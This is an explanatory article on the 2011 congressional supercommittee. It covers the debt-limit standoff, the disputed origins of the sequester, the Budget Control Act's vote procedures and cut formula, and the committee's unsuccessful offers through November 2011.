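# The 2011 congressional supercommittee and the automatic cuts that failed to force a deal

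## The 2011 debt-limit standoff and the idea of a penalty for not agreeing

The Joint Select Committee on Deficit Reduction, nicknamed the supercommittee, was a panel of six Republican and six Democratic members of the United States Congress who tried in the autumn of 2011 to agree on a plan to shrink the federal deficit. Congress created it in the Budget Control Act, which President Barack Obama signed on 2 August 2011. The members had until 23 November to approve a bill saving at least $1.5 trillion over ten years. If no bill saving at least $1.2 trillion became law, automatic spending cuts would make up the shortfall, half of them in defence and half elsewhere. The people who wrote those cuts into the law chose them because hardly anyone in either party wanted them. The committee approved no bill, and the cuts began in March 2013.

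The automatic cuts were a forcing device, a rule meant to produce agreement by penalizing failure to agree. Congress adopted one because the debt-limit standoff had just brought it within days of a much worse penalty, a possible federal default.

### The debt limit and the budget

The government runs a deficit when it spends more in a year than it takes in. It borrows to cover the difference, and the debt limit is the legal ceiling on the total it may owe. Congress first set an overall ceiling in 1917, according to *The Debt Limit Since 2011* (2022), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress. The ceiling covers nearly all federal debt, including what the government owes to its own trust funds.

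Congress votes on the debt limit separately from spending and taxes, so it can pass a tax cut or a new programme and later refuse the borrowing that pays for it. When the debt reaches the limit, the Treasury can keep paying its bills for a while by using "extraordinary measures", such as suspending investments in civil servants' retirement funds. Once those measures and its cash run out, the government stops paying some of what it owes, which is a debt default. Coming close to default also raises borrowing costs, because investors want higher interest on securities that mature around the date when the Treasury might run out of money. The Government Accountability Office (2026) studied the standoffs from 2011 to 2023 in *Debt Limit* and estimates that the 2011 standoff immediately added $26 million to $27 million, in 2024 dollars, to borrowing costs. That is very little for a government that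 borrows trillions, but the estimate excludes any lasting loss of investors' confidence, and an actual default would be much more serious.

Congress sets discretionary spending each year in appropriations acts. This includes most of the defence budget and much federal spending on education and infrastructure. Mandatory spending is set by standing law. People who qualify for Medicare, the health programme for older and disabled Americans, receive it without an annual vote, and Congress has to change the law to spend less on it. A minority in the Senate can often block such a change with a filibuster, which means refusing to let debate end. Overcoming a filibuster normally takes 60 of the 100 senators. Sequestration is the automatic cancellation of spending authority by formula, without a new vote on which programmes to cut. People in Washington call an instance of it "the sequester".

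### How the standoff ended in a postponement

Republicans won the House of Representatives in November 2010 on a promise to cut spending. Deficits had been running at their highest levels relative to the economy since the Second World War, according to Reuters' *Timeline* (2011). Democrats still held the Senate and the presidency, but the debt was approaching its ceiling of $14.3 trillion, and the president needed the House's votes to raise it. In early May 2011 the Speaker of the House, John Boehner, demanded spending cuts larger than the increase in borrowing. The Treasury expected to start running out of cash on 2 August.

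*How Washington took the US to the brink and back* (2011), a Reuters reconstruction in the Mail & Guardian, is the fullest contemporary account of the next three months. It draws on interviews with dozens of officials, lobbyists and aides. In that account, Boehner had little room to bargain because many of the 87 newly elected Republicans felt they owed more to the activists of the Tea Party, the anti-spending movement that had helped elect them, than to their own leaders. In April, 59 House Republicans had voted against a bill cutting $38 billion because it cut too little.

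Disagreements over taxes ended two sets of negotiations. Vice-President Joe Biden led a group of lawmakers who found more than $1 trillion in spending cuts that both sides could accept, but Eric Cantor, the House majority leader, walked out at the end of June because the two sides could not agree on taxes. Obama and Boehner, meanwhile, were working privately on a "grand bargain" worth about $4 trillion over ten years. Democrats would accept savings in programmes such as Medicare, and Republicans would accept a rewritten tax code that brought in more money. Boehner broke off those talks on 22 July, saying the White House had changed its demands. White House officials thought he was unwilling, or unable, to confront the conservatives in his party.

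Negotiators in Congress then divided the problem. Limits on annual discretionary spending, the relatively easy part, would become law at once, while the harder decisions about benefits and taxes would wait. To make Congress return to those decisions, the plan called for a second debt-limit vote a few months later, which would renew the threat of default. At about ten in the evening on 23 July, Obama told Boehner that he would veto such a bill and suggested that they find another way to make sure Congress followed through.

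The White House's *Bipartisan Debt Deal*, a fact sheet on the final agreement, presented the automatic cuts as a way to press legislators to compromise without the threat of a debt default. On this view, the sequester was deliberately less severe than a default. Its designers wanted a penalty bad enough to frighten legislators into a deal but mild enough that the country would survive it if they failed to reach one.

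Reaching a deal took one more week. The House passed Boehner's own bill by 218 votes to 210 on 29 July, two days later than planned. He had postponed the vote once to rewrite the bill, after the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills cost or save, found smaller savings than he had claimed, and again because he lacked the votes. The Senate defeated the bill two hours after it passed the House. The next day the House voted down a rival plan from Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate. Biden and Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, worked out a deal that weekend, mostly by telephone. The House passed it by 269 votes to 161, with Democrats split 95 to 95, and the Senate passed it by 74 to 26 (Moorhead 2012, *Barack Obama says Congress owns sequestration cuts*).

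The Act raised the debt limit by at least $2.1 trillion, enough to last past the 2012 election. It capped discretionary spending for ten years, which the Congressional Budget Office expected to save $917 billion. Everything the two parties had failed to settle in July went to the supercommittee, which could propose changes to spending, taxes or both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011*. By the Congressional Research Service's count, most statutory reforms of the budget process over some forty years had also come in laws that dealt with the debt limit, perhaps because the reforms made an unpopular vote to raise the limit easier to cast.

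### Who proposed the automatic cuts

As the cuts approached, neither party wanted to be held responsible for the idea. In a presidential debate on 22 October 2012, Obama said, "The sequester is not something that I've proposed," and attributed it to Congress. Two days later, Jacob Lew, Obama's budget director in 2011, said that Republicans in Congress had insisted on an automatic trigger.

The journalist Bob Woodward (2013), in a newspaper column drawing on his book about the negotiations, contradicted both men. He wrote that Lew and the White House's congressional liaison, Rob Nabors, devised the automatic cuts and, with Obama's approval, took the plan to Reid at 2:30 in the afternoon on 27 July 2011. His sources were two senior White House aides who had been directly involved. Nabors told others that the plan was the only thing they had left. Some senior Republican staff did not at first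 know what a sequester was, since the idea came from the budget fights of the 1980s. Lew knew because he had been an aide to the Speaker of the House when Congress passed the original version, the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law of 1985, as Don Wolfensberger recalls in the Wilson Center's *Rubber-Band Politics' Snapback Sting*.

Lew partly conceded the point at a Senate hearing in February 2013. He said that with every other option closed, they had gone back to the 1980s plan for a consequence "so unacceptable to everyone that we would be able to get action". He still said that the administration had not been the side pressing for an enforcement mechanism. Later that month the White House press secretary, Jay Carney, acknowledged that the White House had proposed the idea.

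The evidence that the sequester was not Obama's idea is weaker than it looks. Avlon's *The PowerPoint That Proves It’s Not Obama’s Sequester After All* published slides that Boehner's office had sent to Republican members on 31 July 2011, which presented sequestration as a guarantee that Congress would act on the committee's bill. They show that Boehner was promoting the cuts to his own members four days after Lew and Nabors went to see Reid. His spokesman replied that the slides only described a law Obama had insisted on. Mother Jones' *Whose Idea Was the Sequester?* collected three press reports from the last week of July, each of which credited a different originator. However, two of the reports concern the committee. Only the third mentions automatic cuts, and it describes the talks between McConnell and Biden on 30 July, which also came after the meeting with Reid.

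Woodward's account holds up on the narrower question of who drafted the spending-only sequester. Lew's broader claim, that the demand for a trigger came from Republicans, is harder to accept in full. Republicans did want to guarantee the second round of savings, through a second debt-limit vote. But the White House had itself called in April 2011 for a "debt failsafe", a trigger that would cut spending automatically if the debt was not on course to stabilise relative to the economy by 2014. Gore (2013) also observed in *The ‘Obamaquester’* that the cuts could not have become law without votes from both parties.

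Earlier drafts of the penalty included tax revenue. Obama's April trigger would have reached "spending through the tax code", meaning tax breaks. In July, the White House again wanted tax revenue in the penalty at first, according to *Who is responsible for the looming ‘sequester’ spending cuts?* (2013), a Washington Post fact-check. Its negotiators proposed that failure to agree should end the tax cuts for high earners passed under President George W. Bush. Republicans replied that it should then also repeal the individual mandate, the requirement in Obama's health-care law that people carry insurance. Each side had picked the thing the other would most hate to lose, and both proposals were dropped. Woodward adds that the final bargain between Biden and McConnell kept tax increases out of the sequester, and that in return Obama got a debt-limit increase that would spare him another such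 negotiation before the election.

Legislators will only vote for a penalty they can accept. The pair of threats that survived was the one neither side had found intolerable in advance, which raises some doubt about whether it was strong enough to force a deal.

### Why the cuts threatened both parties

The final penalty combined cuts to defence with cuts to domestic programmes. Defence made up only about 20 percent of the budget but would take half of the cuts, according to the House Budget Committee Democrats' *Summary of the Budget Control Act of 2011* (2011). Negotiators counted this as the penalty for Republicans. The penalty for Democrats was the loss of money for things like education and infrastructure. The law spared Social Security (the public pension), Medicaid (health care for people on low incomes) and most other programmes for the poor, and it limited cuts to Medicare.

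In the White House's *Press Briefing* (2011) from the day before the signing, Carney told reporters that a well-designed trigger gives Congress a huge incentive not to pull it, and that this one would be equally onerous for both sides. Republican leaders reasoned the same way. Boehner told his colleagues that the cuts would devastate defence and, from the Democrats' point of view, their domestic priorities. "This is never going to happen," he said, in a passage of Woodward's book that Moorhead quotes.

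### The logic of a penalty default

Contract law has a name for this sort of threat. A contract that leaves something out needs a rule for filling the gap, and lawyers call that rule a default. One might expect a sensible default to give the parties roughly what they would have chosen for themselves. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, in an article on incomplete contracts, described defaults that do the reverse. As Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, summarises the idea, a penalty default fills the gap in a way that at least one party dislikes, so that the parties will write their own term to avoid it and reveal information as they do so. Suppose a buyer and a seller sign a contract that names no quantity, and the rule is that the court will then enforce nothing at all. The rule is useless as a guess at what they wanted. It is quite good at getting people to write down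 a number. (Scholars have argued ever since about which actual rules, if any, fit the description.)

The supercommittee's trigger had the same structure as Ayres and Gertner's penalty default but a different purpose. Its designers wanted concessions rather than disclosure, so the penalty had to hurt every party whose consent a deal needed. Congress was also threatening itself, whereas a court stands outside the contract it enforces. That made the trigger a precommitment, which Ho (2015), in *Budgeting on Autopilot*, following the philosopher Jon Elster, defines as an act that makes it harder for oneself to choose some option later. Elster's standard example is Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before his ship passed the Sirens. Unlike Ulysses, Congress could still release itself, by passing a later law to change the Budget Control Act.

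A little arithmetic makes the theory precise enough to test. Take a bloc to be a group of legislators whose consent a deal needs, here usually one party's members. A bloc accepts a deal if the deal is no worse for it than failure, that is, if

value of the deal ≥ (1 − p) × s + w

The term s is the value of the penalty to that bloc, and is negative if the penalty hurts. The term p is the chance that the bloc escapes the penalty without giving anything up, for instance because Congress repeals it in time. The term w is the value of anything else that failure brings, good or bad. It could include the expiration of the Bush tax cuts, which in 2011 was already set for 1 January 2013, just as the sequester was due to begin. The White House counted on the two events together to force a deal.

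In an example with invented numbers, the deal is worth −6 to each bloc, after allowing for whatever the bloc likes about a smaller deficit. The −6 might reflect higher taxes for Republicans and lower Medicare spending for Democrats. The penalty is worth −10 to each bloc. Nobody expects to escape it and failure brings nothing else, so p and w are both zero. Failure is then worth (1 − 0) × (−10) + 0 = −10 to each bloc, which is worse than the deal, so both accept. Without the penalty, failure is worth 0, so both would refuse the deal.

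The condition has to hold for both blocs. A bill had to pass a Republican-controlled House and a Democratic-controlled Senate, so either bloc could stop it if it preferred failure, however much the other feared the cuts. In the base case, each bloc prefers a deal to failure by 4 units. The real committee produced no bill, so for at least one bloc, either some number differed from the base case or the comparison leaves out something that mattered.

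## How the law worked: the committee, the guaranteed vote and the automatic cuts

The *Budget Control Act of 2011* (U.S. Congress, 2011) settled much of what each bloc had to weigh: how a deal could pass, what would happen if none did and when those consequences would take effect. Sections 401 and 402 created the committee and guaranteed its plan a vote. Section 302 set out the cuts that would follow if no plan became law. Section 301 raised the debt limit whether or not the committee succeeded.

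### Twelve members and seven votes

The Act let the Speaker, the House minority leader, and the Senate majority and minority leaders each appoint three members. Because each party has one leader in each chamber, the committee would have had six Republicans and six Democrats whichever party controlled Congress. Boehner and Reid also each named a co-chair. Members served for the life of the committee. If one left, the leader who had appointed that member chose the replacement, but the Act gave leaders no power to dismiss a member who defied them.

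A plan needed seven votes, cast in person, so at least one member had to side with the other party. On paper, one Republican joining the six Democrats could have sent a tax increase to the floor, and one Democrat joining the six Republicans could have sent a cut in Medicare.

The committee's $1.5 trillion goal covered fiscal years 2012 to 2021, or October 2011 through September 2021. Missing it carried no penalty in itself, because $1.2 trillion in deficit reduction was enough to avoid the automatic cuts. The Act put no subject off limits, and the only thing the committee's bill had to contain was a statement of how much it would reduce the deficit. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in August 2011 that the committee could even use its bill to change or cancel the automatic cuts.

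The committee had less time to negotiate than its deadline of 23 November suggested. Members could not vote on a text until they had had the Congressional Budget Office's estimates for 48 hours, a sensible precaution after the trouble with Boehner's bill in July. According to the Senate Budget Committee's *Informed Budgeteer* (2011), a bulletin on budget law, the office's director told the supercommittee that he would need draft legislation by early November to finish before the deadline. The Act allowed the supercommittee to hold its first meeting as late as 16 September, which would have left about seven weeks to agree on the substance.

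### What the guaranteed vote guaranteed

If seven members had approved a plan on 23 November, they would have had until 2 December to send it to the President and the leaders of Congress. On the next day that each chamber met, its majority leader, or a member the leader chose, would have had to introduce the plan as a bill. The standing committees, which normally write and amend legislation in their own fields, would then have had until 9 December to send the bill back to their chamber. They could have recommended that the chamber reject the bill, but they could not have changed it. A Senate committee that missed that deadline would have lost the bill automatically. In the House, a member would have had to move to take the bill away from the committee, and the House would have voted on that motion after twenty minutes of debate.

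On the floor, the House would have debated the bill for two hours and the Senate for at most thirty, with the Senate's time split equally between the two party leaders. Neither chamber could amend it. Both had to hold their final votes by 23 December, and a simple majority in each would have been enough to pass it.

This was a large departure for the Senate. Opponents of an ordinary bill can filibuster the motion to take it up, then a major amendment, then the bill itself. The majority may need 60 votes to end each filibuster, and each attempt takes several days. Under the Act, senators could not debate the motion to take up the committee's bill, and the time limit covered everything after it, so the bill would need only 51 votes rather than 60.

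The House has no filibuster, and its majority can already set the terms of debate, so the guaranteed vote mattered there because it limited the leaders' control over which bills come up. The Congressional Research Service noted that the procedures served "a numerical majority, and not necessarily the partisan majority". Nearly all the House's Democrats and a few dozen Republicans could have passed the bill against the Speaker's wishes. The leaders could no longer keep a plan off the floor, but they had already chosen the twelve committee members who would decide whether to propose one.

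"Guaranteed vote" is still a slight exaggeration. Each chamber would first have voted on whether to take up the bill, and a majority could have refused. A refusal would have been final in the House, where the Act allowed only one such motion, but supporters in the Senate could have tried again. A majority in either chamber could also have taken up the bill and then defeated it. If both chambers had passed it, the President could have vetoed it, and Congress would have needed two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto. The Act limited Senate debate on a veto to an hour but did not change the two-thirds requirement.

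The guaranteed vote protected any committee bill from delay, amendments and filibusters, but it did nothing to resolve the disagreement over taxes, which had ended both sets of talks that summer before they produced a bill.

These protections applied only once seven members had approved a text, a condition set at the start of section 402. The Act told the committee to vote by 23 November, but the only direct consequence of not voting was that the protections lapsed. The Act had no tie-breaker, no fallback text and no provision for sending each party's plan to the floor if the committee split. Six members could therefore block any plan by declining to agree, and no one in Congress outside the committee would have to vote.

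A second issue of the Senate Budget Committee's *Informed Budgeteer* (2011) compares the supercommittee with the commissions that choose which military bases to close. A base-closure list takes effect unless Congress passes a law to stop it, while the supercommittee's plan would die unless Congress passed it. Congress had used the base-closure process five times since 1988 and closed more than 300 bases. It might not have been able to use the same rule for the supercommittee, because closing bases is a much narrower job than rewriting taxes and Medicare, and it is hard to imagine either party letting twelve people's changes to those take effect by default.

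The protections would also have lapsed if the two chambers had not both passed the bill by 23 December. As Ho notes, Congress could still have avoided the cuts by passing the committee's plan under its ordinary rules before 15 January 2012, but a Senate minority could then have filibustered it. If the House had amended the bill, it would also have lost its protections in the Senate, because it would no longer have been the committee's text.

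Section 404 acknowledged each chamber's right to change these rules at any time without the other's permission. Either chamber could therefore withdraw its guarantee of a vote. The wider argument about the penalty includes whether rules of this kind can bind Congress at all.

### The formula for the automatic cuts

If no committee bill saving $1.2 trillion had become law by 15 January 2012, section 302 took over. Let X be the savings, in billions of dollars, from whatever committee bill Congress had enacted. The cut for each year was then

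(1,200 − X) × 0.82 ÷ 9

Multiplying by 0.82 takes off the 18 percent of the target that the Act counted as savings on interest, since a government that spends less borrows less. Dividing by 9 spreads the remainder evenly over fiscal years 2013 to 2021. Half of each year's cut fell on defence and half on everything else.

The committee produced nothing, so the shortfall was the full $1,200 billion. Subtracting 18 percent, or $216 billion, left $984 billion. Spread over nine years, that came to about $109.3 billion a year, or $54.7 billion from each half of the budget. If the committee had found $600 billion and Congress had enacted it, the shortfall and every later figure would have halved, to about $54.7 billion a year in total and $27.3 billion from each half.

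The table shows the calculations for those two cases and a third, a $900 billion bill that the Congressional Research Service used as an example. The percentages at the bottom are for 2013 and are based on spending projections in the Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Impact of Automatic Budget Enforcement Procedures* (2011).

| | No committee bill | $600 billion bill | $900 billion bill |
|---|---|---|---|
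| Shortfall from $1.2 trillion | $1,200 billion | $600 billion | $300 billion |
| After taking off 18% for interest | $984 billion | $492 billion | $246 billion |
| Cut per year | $109.3 billion | $54.7 billion | $27.3 billion |
| Defence's half | $54.7 billion | $27.3 billion | $13.7 billion |
| Everything else's half | $54.7 billion | $27.3 billion | $13.7 billion |
| Cut to defence, 2013 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
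| Cut to most of Medicare, 2013 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cut to other non-exempt programmes, 2013 | 7.8% | 2.9% | 1.2% |

The penalty was therefore proportional to the shortfall. Each $100 billion in savings from the committee would have reduced the automatic cuts by about $9.1 billion a year. Members who could not agree on $1.2 trillion still had a reason to agree on $300 billion, if they disliked the automatic cuts more than the savings that would replace them.

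However, only savings from the committee's own bill could reduce or prevent the automatic cuts. If Congress had passed another group's bill saving the same amount, the cuts would still have taken effect unless that bill also amended the Budget Control Act.

The formula also meant that the law called for deficit reduction whether or not the committee reached a deal. The day before Obama signed the Act, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would save at least $2.1 trillion over ten years, including $1.2 trillion from either the committee's plan or the automatic cuts. The members were deciding whether to replace those cuts with savings they had chosen themselves, so someone who cared only about the size of the deficit had little reason to mind if they failed.

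The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the automatic cuts would save about $1.1 trillion, a little less than their target. Agencies often spend money some time after Congress provides it, so about $60 billion of the savings would come after 2021. Cutting Medicare would also reduce the premiums that patients pay into it, which together with similar effects would offset $31 billion of the savings. The office estimated interest savings at $169 billion, well below the $216 billion that the Act assumed.

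### How the cuts would fall

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that Lew headed in 2011, had to calculate the cuts, and the President then had to order them. Neither had much discretion. For 2013, the order would cut every non-exempt defence account by the same percentage, and most other accounts by a separate uniform percentage.

The defence calculation is simple because almost all defence spending is discretionary. The Act's starting limit for defence in 2013 was $546 billion, so a cut of $54.7 billion amounts to 10 percent.

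The non-defence cuts are harder to calculate because the Act limited the cut to most Medicare spending to 2 percent. In 2013 the non-defence spending open to cuts consisted of about $501 billion in discretionary programmes, $542 billion in Medicare and $63 billion in other mandatory programmes. A uniform cut of 5 percent would have saved the required $54.7 billion. Under the limit, the Medicare cut could save only about $11 billion, so the other $564 billion had to be cut by 7.8 percent to save the remaining $44 billion.

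The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the 2 percent limit would move $133 billion of cuts from Medicare to other domestic programmes over nine years. Discretionary programmes, such as education and research, would absorb $116 billion of that.

Medicare's limit also had an odd effect on partial deals. If the supercommittee had produced a bill saving $600 billion, a uniform cut across the domestic half would have been about 2.5 percent. Because that is above Medicare's 2 percent limit, Medicare would have lost as much as if the supercommittee had failed completely, and other domestic programmes would have received all the relief. Their cut would have fallen from 7.8 percent to 2.9 percent, while the defence cut would have fallen only from 10 percent to 5 percent. The Senate Budget Committee calculated that the limit would have no effect once the supercommittee had saved about $720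 billion.

The indiscriminate cuts that made sequestration notorious were meant to last only a year for discretionary programmes. From 2014 the Act lowered the annual spending caps instead, and Congress could decide what to cut to stay within them. Mandatory programmes that were not exempt faced a new sequester every year. The dollar amounts of the cuts stayed the same while budgets grew, so the percentage cuts shrank from 10 percent to 8.5 percent for defence by 2021, and from 7.8 percent to 5.5 percent for domestic discretionary programmes.

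The Act also kept the penalty on both defence and domestic spending. It originally set a single cap on all discretionary spending from 2014 onwards, so Congress could have protected defence by cutting domestic programmes more, or the reverse. If the committee failed, the Act split that cap in two for every year up to 2021, one for defence and one for everything else. Money saved on education could then not be spent on defence. Ho suggests that some members may have wanted the split to penalise supporters of defence spending and draw them into a bargain.

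### What the cuts left alone

The Act took its list of protected programmes from the 1985 law behind the original sequester. The list as it stood before the supercommittee, in the U.S. Code's *Exempt programs and activities* (2010), covered Social Security, Medicaid and every programme run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. The list in the Congressional Research Service's *Budget “Sequestration” and Selected Program* (2013) also includes children's health insurance, food assistance, cash aid to poor families, income support for poor people who are old or disabled, and refundable tax credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no income tax.

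The exempt programmes were among the government's largest. In 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service, Social Security cost $701 billion, Medicaid grants $293 billion and refundable credits $109 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that about 70 percent of mandatory spending was exempt. Most of the rest was Medicare, which could be cut by no more than 2 percent. The cuts therefore fell mainly on discretionary programmes, which made up 31 percent of the 2014 budget but would have borne 85 percent of that year's reductions.

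The law also gave defence some flexibility. The President could exempt military pay, which was about a sixth of the defence budget in 2010, but the rest of defence would then have to make up the difference. The caps did not limit spending that Congress and the President both labelled as war spending. The Senate Budget Committee reported that by November 2011 some military chiefs had told Congress it should apply that label to ordinary defence costs if the caps proved too tight.

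The committee was free to raise taxes, but the automatic cuts that would follow its failure applied only to spending. Section 302 reduced "discretionary appropriations and direct spending" (the Act's term for mandatory spending). Ho adds that the sequester also left out tax breaks, although a tax break can serve much the same purpose as a spending programme. A central dispute in explanations of the committee's failure is whether these omissions made the penalty tolerable to one party.

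While the committee was sitting, it was also unclear exactly which programmes the automatic cuts would hit. A week before the deadline, the Senate Budget Committee reported that the Office of Management and Budget had not decided whether the cuts would reach veterans' programmes that depend on annual appropriations (they turned out to be exempt). Analysts disagreed about grants for low-income students for similar reasons. The Senate Budget Committee did not expect an official list for quite some time. The formula made the overall size of the cuts clear, so the uncertainty did not ruin the threat, but it gave the people who stood to lose less to campaign against.

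### Why the debt limit did not depend on the committee

In July, Republicans had wanted to use a second debt-limit vote as pressure to secure the second round of savings. The Act provided for a second increase but did not make it depend on those savings.

The first increase in the debt limit was $900 billion, of which $400 billion was available at once. The other $500 billion would follow unless Congress passed a resolution of disapproval within 50 days. When the debt approached the limit again, which officials expected in early 2012, the President could certify that the government needed to borrow more. The limit would then rise by at least another $1.2 trillion, unless Congress enacted a second resolution of disapproval within 15 days. The President could veto either resolution, so stopping an increase would in practice have required a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Legislators who disliked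 the increase could therefore vote against it without much risk of causing a default.

According to a Congressional Research Service list of frequently asked questions, the debt limit increases of up to $2.1 trillion would happen even if Congress took no further action. The committee's work could only enlarge the second increase. If Congress enacted a committee bill that saved more than $1.2 trillion, that increase would match the savings, up to $1.5 trillion, so the committee could add at most $300 billion of borrowing room. Congress could also obtain the larger increase by sending the states a constitutional amendment requiring a balanced budget.

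In the comparison between a deal and failure, w is the value of anything else that failure brings. A looming debt default would have added a very large negative number to w. The Act removed that prospect by raising the debt limit, so the committee worked without the threat that had just driven both parties to agree on the Act. Ho records that the increases lasted until early 2013, long after the committee's deadline.

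The debt limit had to go up, so Congress wrote the law to let it rise unless lawmakers acted to stop it. The committee's plan remained subject to the usual rule that a bill fails unless Congress passes it.

### The timetable

The first cuts would come nearly a year after the trigger. If no committee bill had become law by 15 January 2012, the Office of Management and Budget would revise the spending limits on paper and then, according to the Senate Budget Committee, take no other action for twelve months. The cuts would start on 2 January 2013, after the next presidential election, which gave Congress time to change the law. How much this delay weakened the threat is disputed.

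| Date | Step under the Act | If the step did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2011 | The President signs the Act; $400 billion of new borrowing is available at once | |
| 16 August 2011 | Party leaders finish appointing the twelve members (they met this deadline) | No stated consequence |
| 16 September 2011 | Latest date for the committee's first meeting | No stated consequence |
| 14 October 2011 | Standing committees may send in their suggestions | No consequence; the suggestions were optional |
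| 21 November 2011 | Last day for members to receive cost estimates before a vote on the 23rd | The committee cannot vote in time; the co-chairs announced on this day that they had no agreement |
| 23 November 2011 | The committee votes on a plan | The guaranteed vote lapses |
| 2 December 2011 | The committee sends an approved plan to the President and congressional leaders | No stated consequence |
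| 9 December 2011 | Standing committees send the bill on, unchanged | Senate committees lose the bill automatically; House members may move to take it from theirs |
| 23 December 2011 | Both chambers hold their final votes | The bill loses its protection from amendment and filibuster |
| 15 January 2012 | A committee bill saving $1.2 trillion is law | The automatic cuts are set for 2013, less any savings from a smaller committee bill |
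| 31 January 2012 | The committee ceases to exist | |
| Early 2012 | The debt limit rises by at least $1.2 trillion, with or without a committee bill | Only a resolution of disapproval, probably over a veto, could stop it |
| 2 January 2013 | The first cuts take effect | Congress later postponed them to March 2013 |
| Fiscal years 2014 to 2021 | Lower caps on discretionary spending and a yearly sequester of non-exempt mandatory spending | Spending above a cap triggers a further sequester |

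## What the twelve members offered each other, September to November 2011

A plan needed at least one member to side with the other party, but the four party leaders appointed people who were unlikely to do so. Thurber (2012), in *Agony, Angst, and the Failure of the Supercommittee*, describes the twelve as generally part of the leadership and close to its views. For the Democrats, Reid chose Patty Murray of Washington as co-chair, with Max Baucus of Montana and John Kerry of Massachusetts. Nancy Pelosi, the House minority leader, chose Xavier Becerra of California, James Clyburn of South Carolina and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. For the Republicans, Boehner chose Jeb Hensarling of Texas as the other co-chair, with Dave Camp and Fred Upton of Michigan, and McConnell chose Jon Kyl of Arizona, Rob Portman of Ohio and Pat Toomey of Pennsylvania.

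Most of the members knew the subject well. Baucus chaired the Senate Finance Committee and Camp chaired the House Ways and Means Committee, the two committees that write tax law. Van Hollen was the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, and Portman had been George W. Bush's budget director. Kyl was the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, and Clyburn was the third-ranking Democrat in the House. Baucus, Becerra, Camp and Hensarling had served on Obama's fiscal commission, known as Bowles-Simpson, and all four had voted against its plan, according to the encyclopedia entry *Joint Select Committee on Deficit Reduction*. All six Republicans had signed a pledge not to raise taxes.

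### Seven weeks without an offer

The committee first met on 8 September. Its members spent the next three weeks discussing how many meetings to hold, and when and where to hold them, according to a Reuters reconstruction, *Super committee had glimpse of elusive compromise* (2011). Murray and Hensarling also had to decide who would hold the gavel, and agreed to take turns.

Apart from that first meeting and four hearings with budget experts, the members worked in private. Roll Call's *Rep. Chris Van Hollen Pushing for Tax Reform* (2011) reported that by late September Van Hollen was talking to Camp and Portman about raising revenue by limiting tax breaks, along the lines of the Bowles-Simpson plan. But serious negotiations did not begin until 25 October, according to a New York Times narrative, *The Deficit Deal That Wasn’t* (2011). Draft legislation was due at the Congressional Budget Office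 by early November, so the members had left themselves about two weeks to settle a disagreement that Biden, Boehner and Obama had already failed to resolve.

The full committee last met privately on 26 October and held its last public hearing on 1 November, according to the journalist Mike Allen, quoted in Political Wire's *Why the Supercommittee Failed* (2011). After that, the members bargained in small groups.

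### The October offers

The committee published none of its offers. The figures here come from aides and reporters, and accounts differ by about $100 billion. Unless otherwise noted, the figures cover ten years and exclude savings Congress had already enacted.

On 25 October, Democrats led by Baucus offered to reduce deficits by about $3 trillion, including $1.3 trillion in new taxes. They also wanted a jobs package costing perhaps $450 billion. In return they offered $475 billion in savings from Medicare and Medicaid, and a switch to the "chained" consumer price index, a measure of inflation that rises more slowly than the usual one. Social Security payments rise with inflation, so the switch would have slowed their growth. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a liberal research group, tabulated the offers in *Republican Plan Contains Minuscule Revenue Increase Alongside Deep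 Cuts in Medicare*. By its count, the Democrats offered larger health savings than Bowles-Simpson had proposed and over $900 billion less in revenue.

Two of the six Democrats refused to support this offer because of the change to Social Security, according to *Super failure*, an Associated Press report (Espo, 2011). *Boehner committed to 'supercommittee' success* (MPR News, 2011) cited reports that Clyburn and Becerra had not agreed to the offer, though their aides would not confirm this. If those reports were right, the offer had four Democratic votes and needed three Republican ones.

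The Republicans rejected it the next day and proposed savings of $2.2 trillion. Their plan took $685 billion from Medicare and Medicaid and also used the chained index. It included about $640 billion in what they called non-tax revenue, but CBPP found only $40 billion in new taxes, all from applying the chained index to the tax code. The Republicans expected lower tax rates to bring in another $200 billion through economic growth. A Democratic aide called the plan "a joke", and Republicans said the Democrats' insistence on taxes was "not a serious proposal", according to press reports collected in Chalian's *Despite Rhetorical Gridlock, House Leaders Claim to Want a Deficit Deal* (PBS, 2011).

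At the hearing on 1 November, Erskine Bowles, the fiscal commission's Democratic co-chair, suggested a compromise worth $2.6 trillion. He took figures between the two offers in each part of the budget, including $600 billion from health care. For revenue he used $800 billion, the amount Boehner had discussed with Obama in July. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for smaller deficits and had Bowles on its board, analyzed the plan in *Bowles Plan Offers Path to Compromise* and thought it workable. Neither side took it up. Each made a smaller next offer, withdrawing some of its own concessions. CRFB complained in *Let's Add on Instead of Claw-Back* that this would make a deal harder to reach.

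### The meeting of 7 November

On the evening of 7 November, seven members met for nearly three hours in Baucus's private office in the Capitol. The Republicans were Camp, Portman, Toomey and Upton, and the Democrats were Baucus, Kerry and Van Hollen. Their seven votes would have been enough to send a plan to Congress.

The Democrats began with a new proposal worth $2.3 trillion: $1 trillion in taxes, $1 trillion in spending cuts and $300 billion in interest savings. According to Treasury & Risk's *Dems Offer $2.3 Trln Debt Plan* (2011), a Bloomberg report based on the Democrats' own document, Congress would have raised $350 billion at once and had until 1 January 2013 to rewrite the tax code. If it failed, a trigger would have raised $650 billion, half by limiting deductions for high earners and half through a surcharge on income tax. Cuts to benefit programmes would not have begun until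 either the new tax code or the trigger took effect.

The Democrats were therefore proposing a second forcing device to finish the work of the first, and this one included the tax penalty that negotiators had dropped from the sequester in July. Aides told Reuters that two of the Republicans threw up their hands at the mention of $1 trillion in taxes and one thumped the table.

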